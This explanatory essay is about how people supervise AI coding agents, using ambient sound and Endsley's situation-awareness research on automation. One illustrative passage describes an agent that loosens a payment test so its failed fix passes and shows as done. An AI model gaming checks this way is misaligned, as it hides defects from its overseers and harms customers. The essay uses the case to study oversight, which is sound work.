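# Ambient sound for supervising AI agents, and Endsley's model of how supervisors lose track of automation

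## What does supervising AI agents involve, and what is ambient sound?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, with little human input between steps. Its supervisor is the person responsible for noticing and correcting its mistakes. Supervisors often do other work while their agents run, since a task can take from a few minutes to several hours and few people want to spend that time reading the agent's output. As a result, an agent can go wrong while nobody is watching it.

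One proposal is to turn the agents' activity into ambient sound, which is quiet background sound that a person can hear while attending to something else and that changes when the agents' situation changes. The proposal rests on two lines of research, both older than AI agents. In the first, human-factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, have long asked why pilots and plant operators lose track of the automation they oversee. Their best-known answer builds on the American engineer Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness, which she defines as perceiving the relevant facts, understanding them and projecting what comes next. In the second, researchers in auditory display have tried to let people follow factories, hospital patients and computer networks by ear.

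### A working session in 2026

Programming is the clearest example of this work, because many programmers now run several agents at once. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a screen for managing them. Its user guide, *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, suggests a plausible workload for one person: a bug fix, the review of a proposed code change, and an investigation of a "flaky" test, which passes on some runs and fails on others.

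Suppose a developer follows the suggestion. She types three short descriptions, three agents start work, and each gets a row on the screen with a one-line summary of what it is doing. She moves to another window and works on something else, perhaps designing a feature she has not given to an agent. In the background, the agents read files, edit code and run tests.

After a few minutes a notice appears on her desktop. The bug-fix agent needs approval to run a command, and its row has turned yellow. She opens a small panel, reads the command, types a reply and goes back to her design. How often this happens depends on a setting. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the actions instead. Sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max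 and Team plans now normally start in auto mode, while those on Enterprise plans start in Manual. A developer in auto mode is interrupted less often, so there are fewer times when she has to look at what an agent is doing.

The next notice might be a question. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard for people who run several coding agents and illustrates it with an invented developer, Amelia. One of Amelia's agents is writing code that retries a failed data import. It stops to ask whether the program should abandon the whole import when the retries run out or skip the record that caused the problem. The answer depends on what Amelia wants, so the agent waits. She is getting up for a break when the agent's card on the dashboard starts to blink, and she answers before she leaves. If she had left a minute earlier, the agent would have sat idle until she came back.

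Meanwhile the other agents finish. In Claude Code, an agent's row turns green when it finishes and red if it fails. The developer also gets a desktop notification in either case, but only while she keeps the overview screen open. The agents keep working after she closes it. Many tasks end in a pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review before being merged into the main project. The pull request's number turns green once the automated checks have passed and no reviewer is blocking it. The developer then reads the changes, tries out the result, and either accepts it or sends the agent back with corrections.

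Other tools work in much the same way. OpenAI's *Codex app settings* let users choose when the app notifies them that an agent has completed a turn. Zellij is a program for managing terminals, the text windows in which coding agents usually run. In a Zellij tutorial (2026), readers close the window while their agents work and follow them from an inbox, which sorts the agents into groups such as working, done, needs you and error. Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code*, which announced the company's version, describes how users juggled terminal tabs and "an overloaded mental ledger" of what to tackle next before they had such lists.

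### Approving, watching and checking

The developer in this session approves individual steps, watches work in progress, and checks finished work. These three supervisory jobs are easy to confuse, but a tool that helps with one may not help with the others.

When a step needs approval, the agent stops before acting and the supervisor judges the one action it proposes. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, distinguish this job from code review because an action can do damage that never shows up in the code. For example, a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password or another secret.

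Long and colleagues describe watching work in progress as tracking live activity, detecting completions, errors, stalls and requests for input, and deciding which agent needs intervention. The developers they interviewed usually returned to an agent when it had finished, had a question, had hit an error or was taking unexpectedly long. Software can easily announce completions, questions and most errors. Delays are harder to announce because no event marks the point when a two-minute job has run suspiciously long. The supervisor needs a sense of how long the job should take, or someone has to set a timer. An agent that has misunderstood its task may give no signal at all, because its row still correctly shows that it is working.

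After the agent stops, the supervisor checks the finished work against what she wanted. She can take her time because the code will not change in the meantime. But she has to make sense of work that she did not do and may not have seen develop.

Treating watching and checking as separate stages is fairly new. The engineer Thomas Sheridan's older account of "supervisory control", written with autopilots and industrial robots in mind, has five stages: planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the outcome. Monitoring included judging the result. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) revised that account in *The Work Behind Delegation* after observing developers at work with coding agents. They made reviewing completed work its own stage and added a stage called Wait, which has no equivalent in Sheridan's account. During Wait, the agent is running and the developer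 has turned away from it. Some developers use the time to instruct or supervise other agents. One told the researchers, "I do something else—other work, or I just watch YouTube."

Park and colleagues note that developers drift between monitoring and waiting during a single run, reading the output for a while, leaving it, and stopping the agent if something looks badly wrong when they return. Ambient sound is meant for these stretches of waiting. Approval requests already come with a notice, and finished work can wait. But a mistake in the third minute of an hour-long run is easy to correct in the fourth minute and may take much more work to correct at the end, when the agent has built everything else on it.

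### Why a screen is a poor place to half-watch something

In direct monitoring, a person gives a process their main attention, as an air traffic controller does with a radar display. Peripheral monitoring means keeping watch on a process while focusing mainly on another task, as a parent does when cooking dinner with a toddler in the next room.

Bermbach and Eberhardt, in *Audio-visual Cues for Cloud Service Monitoring*, apply this distinction to a job that resembles the supervision of agents. Many companies now expect the small teams that build an online service to keep it running as well. Watching the servers, once the full-time work of an operations team, has become a side task for people whose main work is programming. Those people can keep a dashboard of charts in view, but a dashboard is a tool for direct monitoring: the viewer has to go and fetch the information by looking at it. A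 display for peripheral monitoring works the other way round, and draws the person's attention when there is a reason to. (Bermbach and Eberhardt also list a third form, "serendipitous-peripheral" monitoring, for background information that is pleasant to have and never critical.)

One problem with monitoring agents on a screen is that the developer's eyes are already on her main task, which is probably on a screen too. To check an agent, she must look away, find the right window, read a line or two of text and then return to her task. Between checks she learns nothing. Many people put the agents on a second monitor at the edge of their view, where they can easily notice sudden movement. But Bermbach and Eberhardt argue that this makes movement useless for showing degrees of anything, since people either notice it at once or miss it altogether. A blinking card can therefore signal that an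 agent has a question, but it is hard to see how a card at the edge of view could show that an agent is running a little slower than usual or has begun to touch more files than the task should need. *Continuous Sonification Enhances Adequacy of Interactions in Peripheral Process Monitoring* also starts from the problem that purely visual systems often suit people badly when monitoring is their secondary task.

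Notices are the usual remedy, and they let people look away from the screen. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks*, a guide to customising Claude Code, offers them so that people can switch to other tasks "without checking the terminal". In an ordinary terminal session, a notice comes once a permission request has waited about six seconds, and another comes about a minute after the agent has finished responding if the user has typed nothing since. A notice is either on or off, which is enough for a question or a completion. For something that worsens gradually, somebody has to decide in advance how bad it must get before a notice is sent. Bermbach and Eberhardt point out that a sensitive threshold produces false alarms and a lax one misses real trouble.

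### Sonification, alerts and soundscapes

Hearing is attractive for this kind of half-watching because a listener does not have to face the source and her eyes stay free. Walker and Nees (2011), in *Theory of Sonification*, add that the ear is especially good at recognising changes and patterns over time, and news about a running process comes in that form.

Sonification means representing data or events with non-speech sound. A car's parking sensor does this by beeping faster as the bumper gets closer to the wall. The beeping counts as sonification because it follows a fixed rule, which turns a relation in the data (nearer or farther) into one the driver can hear (faster or slower). The same distance always produces the same rhythm.

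An auditory alert is a short sound played only when a set condition is met. Walker and Nees give the example of a microwave oven's beep and point out how little it conveys. The beep means that the cooking time has run out, but the food may not be cooked. Similarly, a developer who hears a chime at the end of an agent's run knows that the agent has stopped, but still has to find out whether the work is any good.

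A soundscape is a continuous mix of background sounds that changes with the state of the monitored system. (In acoustics, the word covers any environment of sound as people experience it.) The sounds of a busy kitchen are similar. The cook pays no attention to the simmering pot, the oven fan or the dishwasher, but turns round when the simmer becomes a hiss. Nobody designed those sounds to inform the cook. Walker and Nees call such sounds incidental, and give the examples of a running car engine and the rush of wind that gives a driver some idea of her speed. A soundscape for monitoring is meant to produce the same effect for systems that make no useful noise of their own.

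Computer networks are one such system. Vickers's *Sonification for Process Monitoring* includes a recording from Peep, a program from 2000 that monitored a network and triggered recordings of natural sounds based on its state. The sound ran continuously, so an administrator could hear the network's condition change as the mix changed, without waiting for an alarm.

AI agents are equally silent, and some programmers have already built sound tools for them. A soundscape for the developer with three agents might give each agent its own layer, such as rain for the bug fix and birdsong for the flaky test. The rain would grow heavier as the bug-fixing agent edited more files and fade when it was waiting for an answer. The developer could then hear a stalled agent as a gap in the mix, without setting a timer. Only an experiment can show whether a person deep in other work would notice that the rain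 had stopped.

### Two questions

The case for ambient sound is that supervisors miss failures because they have lost awareness of what the automation is doing, and that sound can remedy this. A model can describe a lapse convincingly afterwards and still be little help in predicting one. To predict when supervisors will lose track, Endsley's model must identify in advance the conditions in which awareness will drop, and the people with poor awareness must be the ones who go on to miss the failure.

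A fair test of whether sound helps supervisors keep track would compare it with what the developer already has, which is a list of coloured rows and a notice when an agent stops. Any advantage would also have to last through long working days, because people mute sounds that tire or annoy them. Much also depends on what the sound can convey. An agent editing the wrong file may sound just like one editing the right file, unless the soundscape's designer has found a measurable difference between them.

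## What does Endsley's model say about losing track of automation?

Endsley published the full version of her model in 1995, after several years of research on fighter pilots. Pilots and engineers already talked a great deal about situation awareness (SA) but disagreed about what it was. *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (edited by Gilson, Garland and Koonce, 1994) collects the papers from a conference on the subject. In the opening paper, Lloyd Hitchcock, who worked on air traffic control, reviewed some of the definitions then in use. One researcher had called SA a skill and another a "sixth sense". The editors wrote that the conference's main frustrations included the lack of data behind the theory and the lack of agreement on how to measure SA.

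Endsley treated perception, comprehension and projection as parts of awareness that can fail separately. Her definition applies them to the elements of a situation "within a volume of time and space", and which elements count depends on the job. Her slides for a talk in 2000, *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, list dozens for pilots, including fuel, altitude and an enemy's intentions. A developer's list would be shorter and would include what each agent is working on, which files it has changed, whether its tests pass and what it is waiting for.

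### One mistake at three levels

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer's card twice, and a developer asks an agent to fix this. The project already has a test that buys one item and checks that the shop charged the card exactly once. The agent's fix does not work, so the test fails. The agent then changes "exactly once" to "at least once" in the test. The faulty code now passes, and the agent's row on the developer's screen turns green. This is a silent defect, an error in an agent's work that triggers no visible failure signal.

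Perception (Level 1 in the model) means noticing that the agent has changed the test file. The developer might see the file's name in a list of changes or the edit as it scrolls past. She does not yet need to know why the change matters.

Comprehension (Level 2) means understanding what the change does. She has to combine three facts: the bug was a double charge, the old test would have caught it, and the new test cannot. The green row therefore no longer shows that the agent has fixed anything.

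Projection (Level 3) means foreseeing what will happen as a result. If she accepts the work, the next release will still charge some customers twice. The automated checks will not stop it, because the agent has just disabled the one that would have.

The developer can fail at any of these points. She may never see the edit, or she may see it and mistake it for tidying up. Or she may understand that the test is now too weak but assume a colleague will catch the problem in review, when nobody else will review it.

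Endsley separates awareness from what the developer then decides and does. A supervisor who understands the situation perfectly can still make a poor decision, and one who has missed the edit may reject the work for an unrelated reason and so avoid the harm. Good awareness makes a good outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee one. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley gives this loose connection as one reason people learn so little about how good their own awareness is, since they are often unaware without a bad outcome.

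### Goals, attention and memory

In Endsley's model, what a person notices depends first on her goal. Her active goal activates a mental model, her working understanding of how the relevant system behaves. The mental model directs her attention to what matters for that goal and helps her interpret it and predict what comes next. What she learns may lead her to switch goals. A developer whose goal is to check the payment fix will think about payments and tests, and will probably look at the test file. When her goal is to design a new feature, she uses a different mental model and has little reason to look at the agent.

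Something striking in the environment can also interrupt a developer and make a different goal her priority, as when a row turns red and pulls her out of her design work. Endsley calls this data-driven processing, as opposed to goal-driven, and describes people as alternating constantly between the two. A person who half-watches agents has to rely heavily on such interruptions, since her own goals concern other work for most of the day. But a weakened test isn't striking, so only someone already looking for it is likely to find it.

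Working memory is where people briefly hold and combine a small amount of new information. Endsley says working memory and attention are the main limits on awareness for novices and for anyone in an unfamiliar situation, because they have to work out what each thing means on the spot. The developer in the example has to keep three facts in mind at once to understand the edit, and she may also be keeping track of two other agents and a partly finished design.

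Experts get round this limit by recognising patterns stored in long-term memory. A developer who has seen agents loosen tests before recognises the manoeuvre and knows what usually follows, without having to reason it out. Expertise also has a drawback in Endsley's account. Practice makes some activities automatic, so that they need little attention, and people who act automatically tend to overlook new cues. A developer who has accepted two hundred sound changes in a row may be reading the next one automatically.

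Workload can do harm when it is too high, because people sample too little of their surroundings, or too low, because their attention drifts. Endsley says people perform well between these extremes, when they are involved in the task and aware of the situation without being overloaded. She complains that designers of automation have concentrated on overload and neglected involvement. Automation also doesn't reliably reduce workload. Her slides cite a 1985 study by Earl Wiener in which pilots reported the same workload or more in the critical phases of flight, and later work in which people rated monitoring alone as demanding.

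### How awareness fails

Endsley used the three levels to sort errors by where awareness broke down. *Endsley's taxonomy of Situation Awareness errors*, a summary from a medical study, lists ten kinds of error. The table below pairs each with an invented example from the double-charging case.

| Level | Kind of error | What it could look like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Data not available | The developer's screen shows no list of changed files |
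| 1. Perception | Data hard to detect | The edit is one line among changes to forty files |
| 1. Perception | Failure to monitor | The list is on her second screen, but she is absorbed in her design |
| 1. Perception | Misperception | She reads "at least once" as "exactly once" |
| 1. Perception | Memory loss | She sees the edit, answers another agent's question and forgets it |
| 2. Comprehension | Missing or incomplete mental model | She does not know that agents sometimes alter tests to make them pass |
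| 2. Comprehension | Wrong mental model | She thinks this agent cannot edit tests, as was true of her last tool |
| 2. Comprehension | Over-reliance on defaults | She takes green to mean correct, because it usually does |
| 3. Projection | Missing or incomplete mental model | She does not know that accepted changes reach customers the same night |
| 3. Projection | Over-projection of a trend | The last twenty fixes were sound, so she expects this one to be |

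In 1996, Debra Jones and Endsley used this scheme to classify the SA errors in 143 incidents from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American flight crews report their own mistakes and near misses. They put 76% of the errors at Level 1, 20% at Level 2 and the remaining few per cent at Level 3. Gawron (2019) reproduces the finer breakdown in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review for the research organisation MITRE. The largest category was failure to monitor, in which the information was there but the pilot did not look at it.

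Jones and Endsley also found that those pilots most often failed to look because another task had distracted them, and less often because of a lapse of vigilance or over-reliance on automation. Gawron's example is the Eastern Air Lines jet that crashed in the Everglades near Miami in 1972. Its crew was preoccupied with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the aircraft was descending. Such distraction is a departure from a pilot's job, but a developer who supervises agents while doing her own work is expected to divide her attention.

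These percentages are a limited guide to other people's errors. The pilots could report only incidents they knew about, and the researchers knew the outcome of each incident when they classified the errors. The reports also don't include a count of the flights on which a pilot failed to monitor something and nothing went wrong. The 76% is therefore a share of the errors in reported incidents, and doesn't measure how often pilots lose awareness or how dangerous it is when they do.

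The shares also differ between professions. Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016), in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, had two experts review reports from a German incident system. They found an SA error in 81.5% of the cases. Perception errors occurred in 38% of all cases, comprehension errors in 31.5% and projection errors in 12%. Perception errors therefore made up slightly under half of the cases with an SA error, compared with about three quarters of the errors in the pilots' reports. Hospitals may differ from cockpits, or the two teams may have classified errors differently. Either way, it would be rash to assume that three quarters of a developer's lapses will be failures of perception.

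The line between perception and comprehension is also less clear than it looks in the table. Hitchcock argued that controllers rarely have no picture at all of what is going on, and that a faulty picture causes far more trouble than a missing one. The two views are compatible, because a lapse in perception can produce a faulty picture. A developer who has not looked at an agent for twenty minutes still has a belief about it, based on what was true when she last looked and on assumptions about what it has done since. Her failure to monitor the agent is a perceptual error that leaves her with a wrong understanding of it.

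### Out of the loop

The worry that automation damages awareness is older than Endsley's model. In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", about what happens to operators when engineers automate their work. Engineers automate to remove human error, but they make their own errors in the design, and they leave the operator to watch a machine that usually works and take over when it doesn't. People are bad at watching for rare events. Operators also need more skill than before, because they must understand the automation as well as the process it controls, while their manual skills fade from disuse. And the automation tends to help least when the workload is highest.

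People who watch automation become worse at noticing its failures and at taking over from it. Human-factors engineers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge described it, and Endsley used her model to explain how it happens.

Her slides include the 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The crew was highly experienced and running late. When the controller offered a different runway, they accepted and had to reprogram the flight computer during the descent. They typed "R" for a radio beacon called Rozo, which their charts marked with that letter. In the computer's database, "R" stood for another beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá. The aircraft began a left turn away from Cali, and the crew didn't notice for more than a minute. They kept descending while they spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened and turned back towards their course. Then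 the ground proximity alarm sounded, and the aircraft hit a mountain, killing 159 people.

Endsley points out that the pilots knew their altitude, but there was no indication that they knew how close they were to the terrain. In her terms, they had perceived their altitude without comprehending what it meant in that location.

In a 1995 paper, Endsley and Esin Kiris proposed three mechanisms by which automation could reduce awareness: vigilance and complacency, passive processing, and changes in feedback.

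Vigilance decrement and complacency often occur together, but they are different failings. A **vigilance decrement** is a decline in how well people detect rare events as they spend longer watching, so it affects people who are trying to watch. **Complacency** means checking automation less often than its actual failure rate warrants, usually after a run of successes. Gawron describes an experiment by Victor Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing. A developer who leaves her agents alone for half an hour cannot suffer a vigilance decrement, because she is not watching them. She may be complacent, depending on how often her agents go wrong and how much harm their mistakes do. If serious errors are rare and easy to undo, it is reasonable for her to leave them alone.

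**Passive processing.** People who do a task themselves tend to remember what they chose and why, whereas people who watch a machine do it only receive the results. NASA slides on why people cope badly with automation failures link this to the "generation effect", the finding that people remember material better when they have produced it themselves. The slides distinguish this problem from complacency, in which the operator fails to notice a fault. A passive operator may notice the fault but not understand it, so she responds late or wrongly. Even a developer who read every line of an agent's output could therefore have a weaker grasp of the code than if she had written it. A display that drew her eyes to the agent more often would not fix this by itself.

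**Changes in feedback.** When a machine takes over a task, the operator loses some of the signals that came with doing it and gets others, which may suit the machine's designers better than its supervisors. The Cali pilots had a clear map with their programmed route drawn in magenta, but the line followed the points in the computer even if they were wrong, and the map did not show the mountains. Endsley calls such displays "false worlds". The pilots could check the map against paper charts, but the charts used different names for some of the same points, and people in a hurry tend to ignore a source that is awkward to consult. The one-line summary beside a coding agent has the same weakness, because if the agent has misunderstood its task, a summary based on its own account will probably repeat the misunderstanding.

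Endsley later summarized the argument as the "automation conundrum". The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when needed. By "more" automation she means automation of more functions, for longer periods, at higher levels and over longer sequences of tasks. A coding agent that reads, plans, edits and tests for an hour ranks high on all four.

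### The extension to AI

Endsley's 2023 article takes its title from Bainbridge and adds five ironies for AI. One is that AI still needs supervision because it is not very intelligent. Another is that the more intelligent and adaptive a system becomes, the less people can understand it. Machine learning produces no readable rules from which a supervisor could build a mental model, and the system may change after she has built one. Greater intelligence also hides a system's limits and biases, so people cannot tell when to overrule it. They tend to anchor on its recommendation and then look for evidence that supports it. The more naturally an AI system communicates, the harder it is to tell whether to trust it.

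The remaining irony is the most relevant to losing track of automation. People can often make up for unreliable automation by slowing down and gathering information when they sense that they have lost track. Endsley argues that the more capable the AI, the worse people become at this, because it lowers both their awareness and their ability to tell when that awareness is low. She cites a study of Tesla drivers by Nordhoff and colleagues, in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency and 15% reported mind-wandering and fatigued driving. Both effects may be real because, as Endsley notes, drivers using an autopilot have more freedom to look around, so their awareness can be better at some times and worse at others.

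Part of the article is out of date. Its case for the irony about limited intelligence rests on the ChatGPT of early 2023, which Endsley describes as able only to rephrase what is in its database and predict likely words. Today's agents can do much more than that, but their greater capability does not weaken the argument about supervision. If the conundrum is right, people should supervise better agents less attentively and find the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

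Endsley has since made the same case to industries where mistakes are dangerous. In an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes* (2024), she said that people who monitor AI struggle to stay focused, especially when the system works well. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a one-page summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society that lists Endsley as a contact, states that people cannot effectively overcome AI's limits when they are out of the loop. It recommends showing people in real time what the AI is doing, exposing its biases, providing a safe state to fall back on, and testing the person and the AI together.

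Most of this is extrapolation from other kinds of automation. Endsley reasons that because AI is a form of automation, supervising it brings the same problems, and much of the research behind her claim concerns aircraft, cars and control rooms. The time available to recover could be an important difference. The Cali crew had minutes to regain their understanding, while a developer who finds a puzzling change at the end of a run can usually spend an afternoon on it, provided that she finds it and the agent has not already done something irreversible.

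### Measuring what someone knows

To test any of this, researchers need to measure awareness separately from performance. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because the only evidence that the operator lost SA is the missed failure that the loss is meant to explain. There are three well-known methods.

Endsley's own method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The operator works in a simulator. At unpredictable moments, the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks questions about the situation at the time of the freeze. Then the simulation resumes. The questions come from a prior analysis of what the job requires and cover all three levels, and the experimenter scores the answers against the simulator's record. For the developer with the payment bug, the experimenter might ask which files the agent has changed, whether the passing tests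 show that the double charge is gone, and what will happen if the developer accepts the work now.

Because the screens are blank, SAGAT measures what the operator remembers. That is a demanding standard for a developer, who doesn't need to memorise a list of files she can open in a second. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which the psychologist Francis Durso and colleagues developed in the 1990s, instead keeps the task running and the displays visible. A prompt asks whether the operator is ready for a question, and once she accepts, she answers as quickly as she can. The main measure is how long a correct answer takes. Someone who knows the answer replies at once, someone who knows where to look takes a little longer, and someone who has lost track has to search. The time the operator takes to accept the question is a rough measure of how busy she is. The drawback is that a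 question about the test file may prompt her to look at it when she might not have otherwise.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), from the British researcher R. M. Taylor, relies on the operator's own judgement. After the task she rates ten aspects of it from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands of the situation, such as its complexity; four concern the attention she could supply, such as her concentration and spare capacity; and three concern her understanding, such as the quality of the information she had. The score adds up each group and combines them:

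SA = understanding − (demand − supply)

An operator whose ratings total 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 18 for supply scores 15 − (12 − 18), or 21. SART is cheap and needs no simulator, but people can only rate what they are aware of. The developer who never saw the weakened test had an easy afternoon and saw a green row, so she would probably give herself a high score. Endsley reports in her 2023 article that self-ratings and objective measures of SA correlate very poorly.

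Objective measures involve judgement too. Hitchcock accepted that comparing a pilot's picture of the situation with a snapshot of the simulation was useful, but was uneasy about how much the method relies on the experimenter's choice of facts. His example was altitude, which can mean height above sea level or above the ground. The Cali pilots would have correctly answered a question about their height above sea level.

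### Three meanings of "predict"

Researchers who say that SA predicts failure can mean quite different things by it, and Endsley's model supports some of them better than others.

They may mean that the model identifies the working conditions in which awareness will fall. Endsley does claim this. In her model, workload, stress, complexity, interface design and automation all affect awareness, and according to the conundrum, awareness falls as automation increases and becomes more reliable. An experimenter can test this by giving similar people the same task with different amounts of automation and comparing their awareness scores. However, the claim is about averages, and the model doesn't include a figure for the size of the effect. There can also be exceptions, since automation that frees a person's attention could raise her awareness for a while, as Endsley accepts in the case of drivers.

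Endsley's model also makes weaker predictions about which supervisors will fail and on which tasks. In the model, ability, training and experience affect awareness, and awareness affects decisions, so among supervisors who face the same failure, those with better awareness should catch it more often. Because the link is only probabilistic, some well-informed supervisors will miss the failure and some ill-informed ones will catch it. This claim is hard to refute because Endsley does not say how strong the relationship should be, and almost any positive correlation would fit. The model is more specific about tasks. Supervisors should do worst where the important information is missing, inconspicuous or easy to misread without a good mental model. The weakened test, which appears on the screen only as a green row, meets all three conditions.

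Other researchers have tried to identify poor monitors directly, with a questionnaire about attitudes to automation. Gawron describes a 2001 study by Prinzel and colleagues, who had 40 students watch an automated system for failures while doing two other tasks by hand. Students who scored above the median for "complacency potential" did worse at the monitoring and tended to be more prone to boredom. Complacency potential is a trait, whereas SA is a state that changes as a person works, so the result supports the idea that some people are poorer monitors but doesn't show that awareness is the reason.

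Endsley's model does not predict when a particular supervisor will lose track of her agents. It implies that a developer's awareness of them will start to go stale once her goal changes, as when she turns to her design, but it gives no rate at which this happens and no threshold below which she counts as having lost track. If Endsley is right that people seldom know when their awareness is low, the developer can't be relied on to identify the moment herself either. An alert timed to a lapse of attention would need such a prediction, but a continuous soundscape would not, because it plays whether or not the supervisor has lost track.

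## Do people lose awareness and fail at takeover as automation increases?

Since about 1990, researchers have tested the idea behind Endsley's conundrum by varying how much of a task is automated and then making the automation fail. Most tested students on simplified control tasks, and the main dispute is whether the results hold for professionals doing realistic work.

### A navigation aid that fails

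Endsley and Kiris published one of the first experiments on this question in 1995, in the paper that proposed the three mechanisms. Their participants made route decisions in a car-navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend or make decisions. The experiment had five levels of control. At the lowest, the participant decided alone. At the second, the system made a suggestion and the participant decided. At the third, the system decided but acted only if the participant agreed, and at the fourth, it acted unless the participant vetoed the decision. At the highest, it decided and acted by itself. Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to make the decisions themselves.

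After the failure, people who had been working with full automation took longer to decide than people who had been deciding for themselves all along, and their situation awareness was lower. Intermediate levels of automation impaired people less, which is why Endsley went on to recommend keeping people partly involved. Workload ratings did not differ reliably between the levels, so participants lost awareness without their work getting easier.

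Participants under automation perceived the basic facts of the situation about as well as the others did, but had a poorer comprehension of what those facts meant for the decision. Endsley and Kiris therefore thought that passive processing was the most likely cause. If people had stopped watching, through complacency or a vigilance decrement, they should have missed the basic facts as well. Poorer feedback was also an unlikely cause, since the levels of automation changed who made the decision but not what the participant could see. Endsley and Kiris inferred passive processing by ruling out these alternatives and did not measure it directly.

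### Ten ways to divide the work

A computer can take over part of a task and leave the rest to a person, which a single scale from manual to automatic does not capture well. Endsley and the industrial engineer David Kaber therefore split control tasks into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. They defined ten levels of automation by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both. The table leaves out monitoring, which the person does alone at level 1, the computer does alone at level 10, and both do at every level in between.

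| Level | Generates options | Selects | Implements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
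| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) tested the scheme on 30 university students. Coloured boxes of various sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. The student earned points for eliminating a box and lost points if it reached the centre. There were always too many boxes to eliminate, so the student needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times, at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked SAGAT questions.

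Normal performance improved most when the computer helped to carry out actions that the student had chosen. But after a failure, students who had been working at levels 3 or 8, where they could queue targets for the computer to process, were slower to regain control and then dealt with fewer boxes. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to the students thinking about future targets and paying too little attention to the present. The 1999 report of the experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, concludes more generally that people recover worse when automation has stopped them from carrying out the actions themselves.

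The awareness results fit the conundrum less well. Only comprehension differed between levels, as in the navigation experiment. This time, students understood the state of the task better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where they had handed over some or all of the choice of targets, than at the other levels, including manual control. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to workload, because students who no longer had to choose targets had more time to look around.

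Both results are consistent with Endsley's model. The boxes overloaded people, so automation freed some of their attention, whereas the route decisions presumably left them enough attention to begin with. But if automation can either raise or lower awareness, a designer can't predict awareness from the amount of automation alone. The designer also has to know how busy the person would be without the automation. At level 8, comprehension was better but recovery was worse, so the two parts of the conundrum, lower awareness and poorer takeover, do not always occur together.

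### The lumberjack effect

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments, including these two, in a meta-analysis. They tested what they called the lumberjack effect, after a saying about trees, "the higher they are, the farther they fall." The idea is that more automation makes routine work better and easier, but makes people perform worse when the automation fails, because they lose SA.

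They ranked very different systems by degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does instead of the person. They used a four-stage scheme in which a machine can gather information, analyse it, select an action and carry it out. In a hospital, for example, a machine might flag an abnormal symptom, offer a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and run the drug pump. A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or does more within a stage.

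Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, and treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which compares the two rankings pair by pair. When there are no ties, the formula is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

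A tau of +1 means that every increase in automation went with a higher result, and −1 means that every increase went with a lower one. These are the averages across experiments:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

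All four averages are in the expected direction. They measure how consistently the results followed the order of automation, but not how large the differences were. A statistically significant delay of half a second counts as much as one of ten seconds. Small experiments also bring the averages closer to zero, because they often miss real differences and produce ties.

The figure for SA is the least reliable. Awareness fell with automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two, both by Endsley and Kaber. The average only just reached statistical significance. Onnasch and colleagues also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice from the machine, as evidence of low SA, which makes part of the finding circular.

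Their most practical claim is that people are much more vulnerable when automation stops if it had been selecting actions for them, rather than only analysing information. In the six experiments that compared automation before and after this step, the average tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and dropped to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. However, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same Berlin research group.

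*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports one of the two. In the experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule while doing two other tasks. When a valve or sensor failed, the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. Some worked without help. Others had an aid that diagnosed the fault, an aid that also listed the necessary actions, or an aid that also carried out those actions once the student agreed. All three aids improved performance and reduced workload. When students later had to manage without their aid, only those who had used the most automated one had trouble. In this experiment, the trouble appeared when the aid carried out the actions, one step later than the line the meta-analysis proposes.

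### Nuclear operators in a simulator

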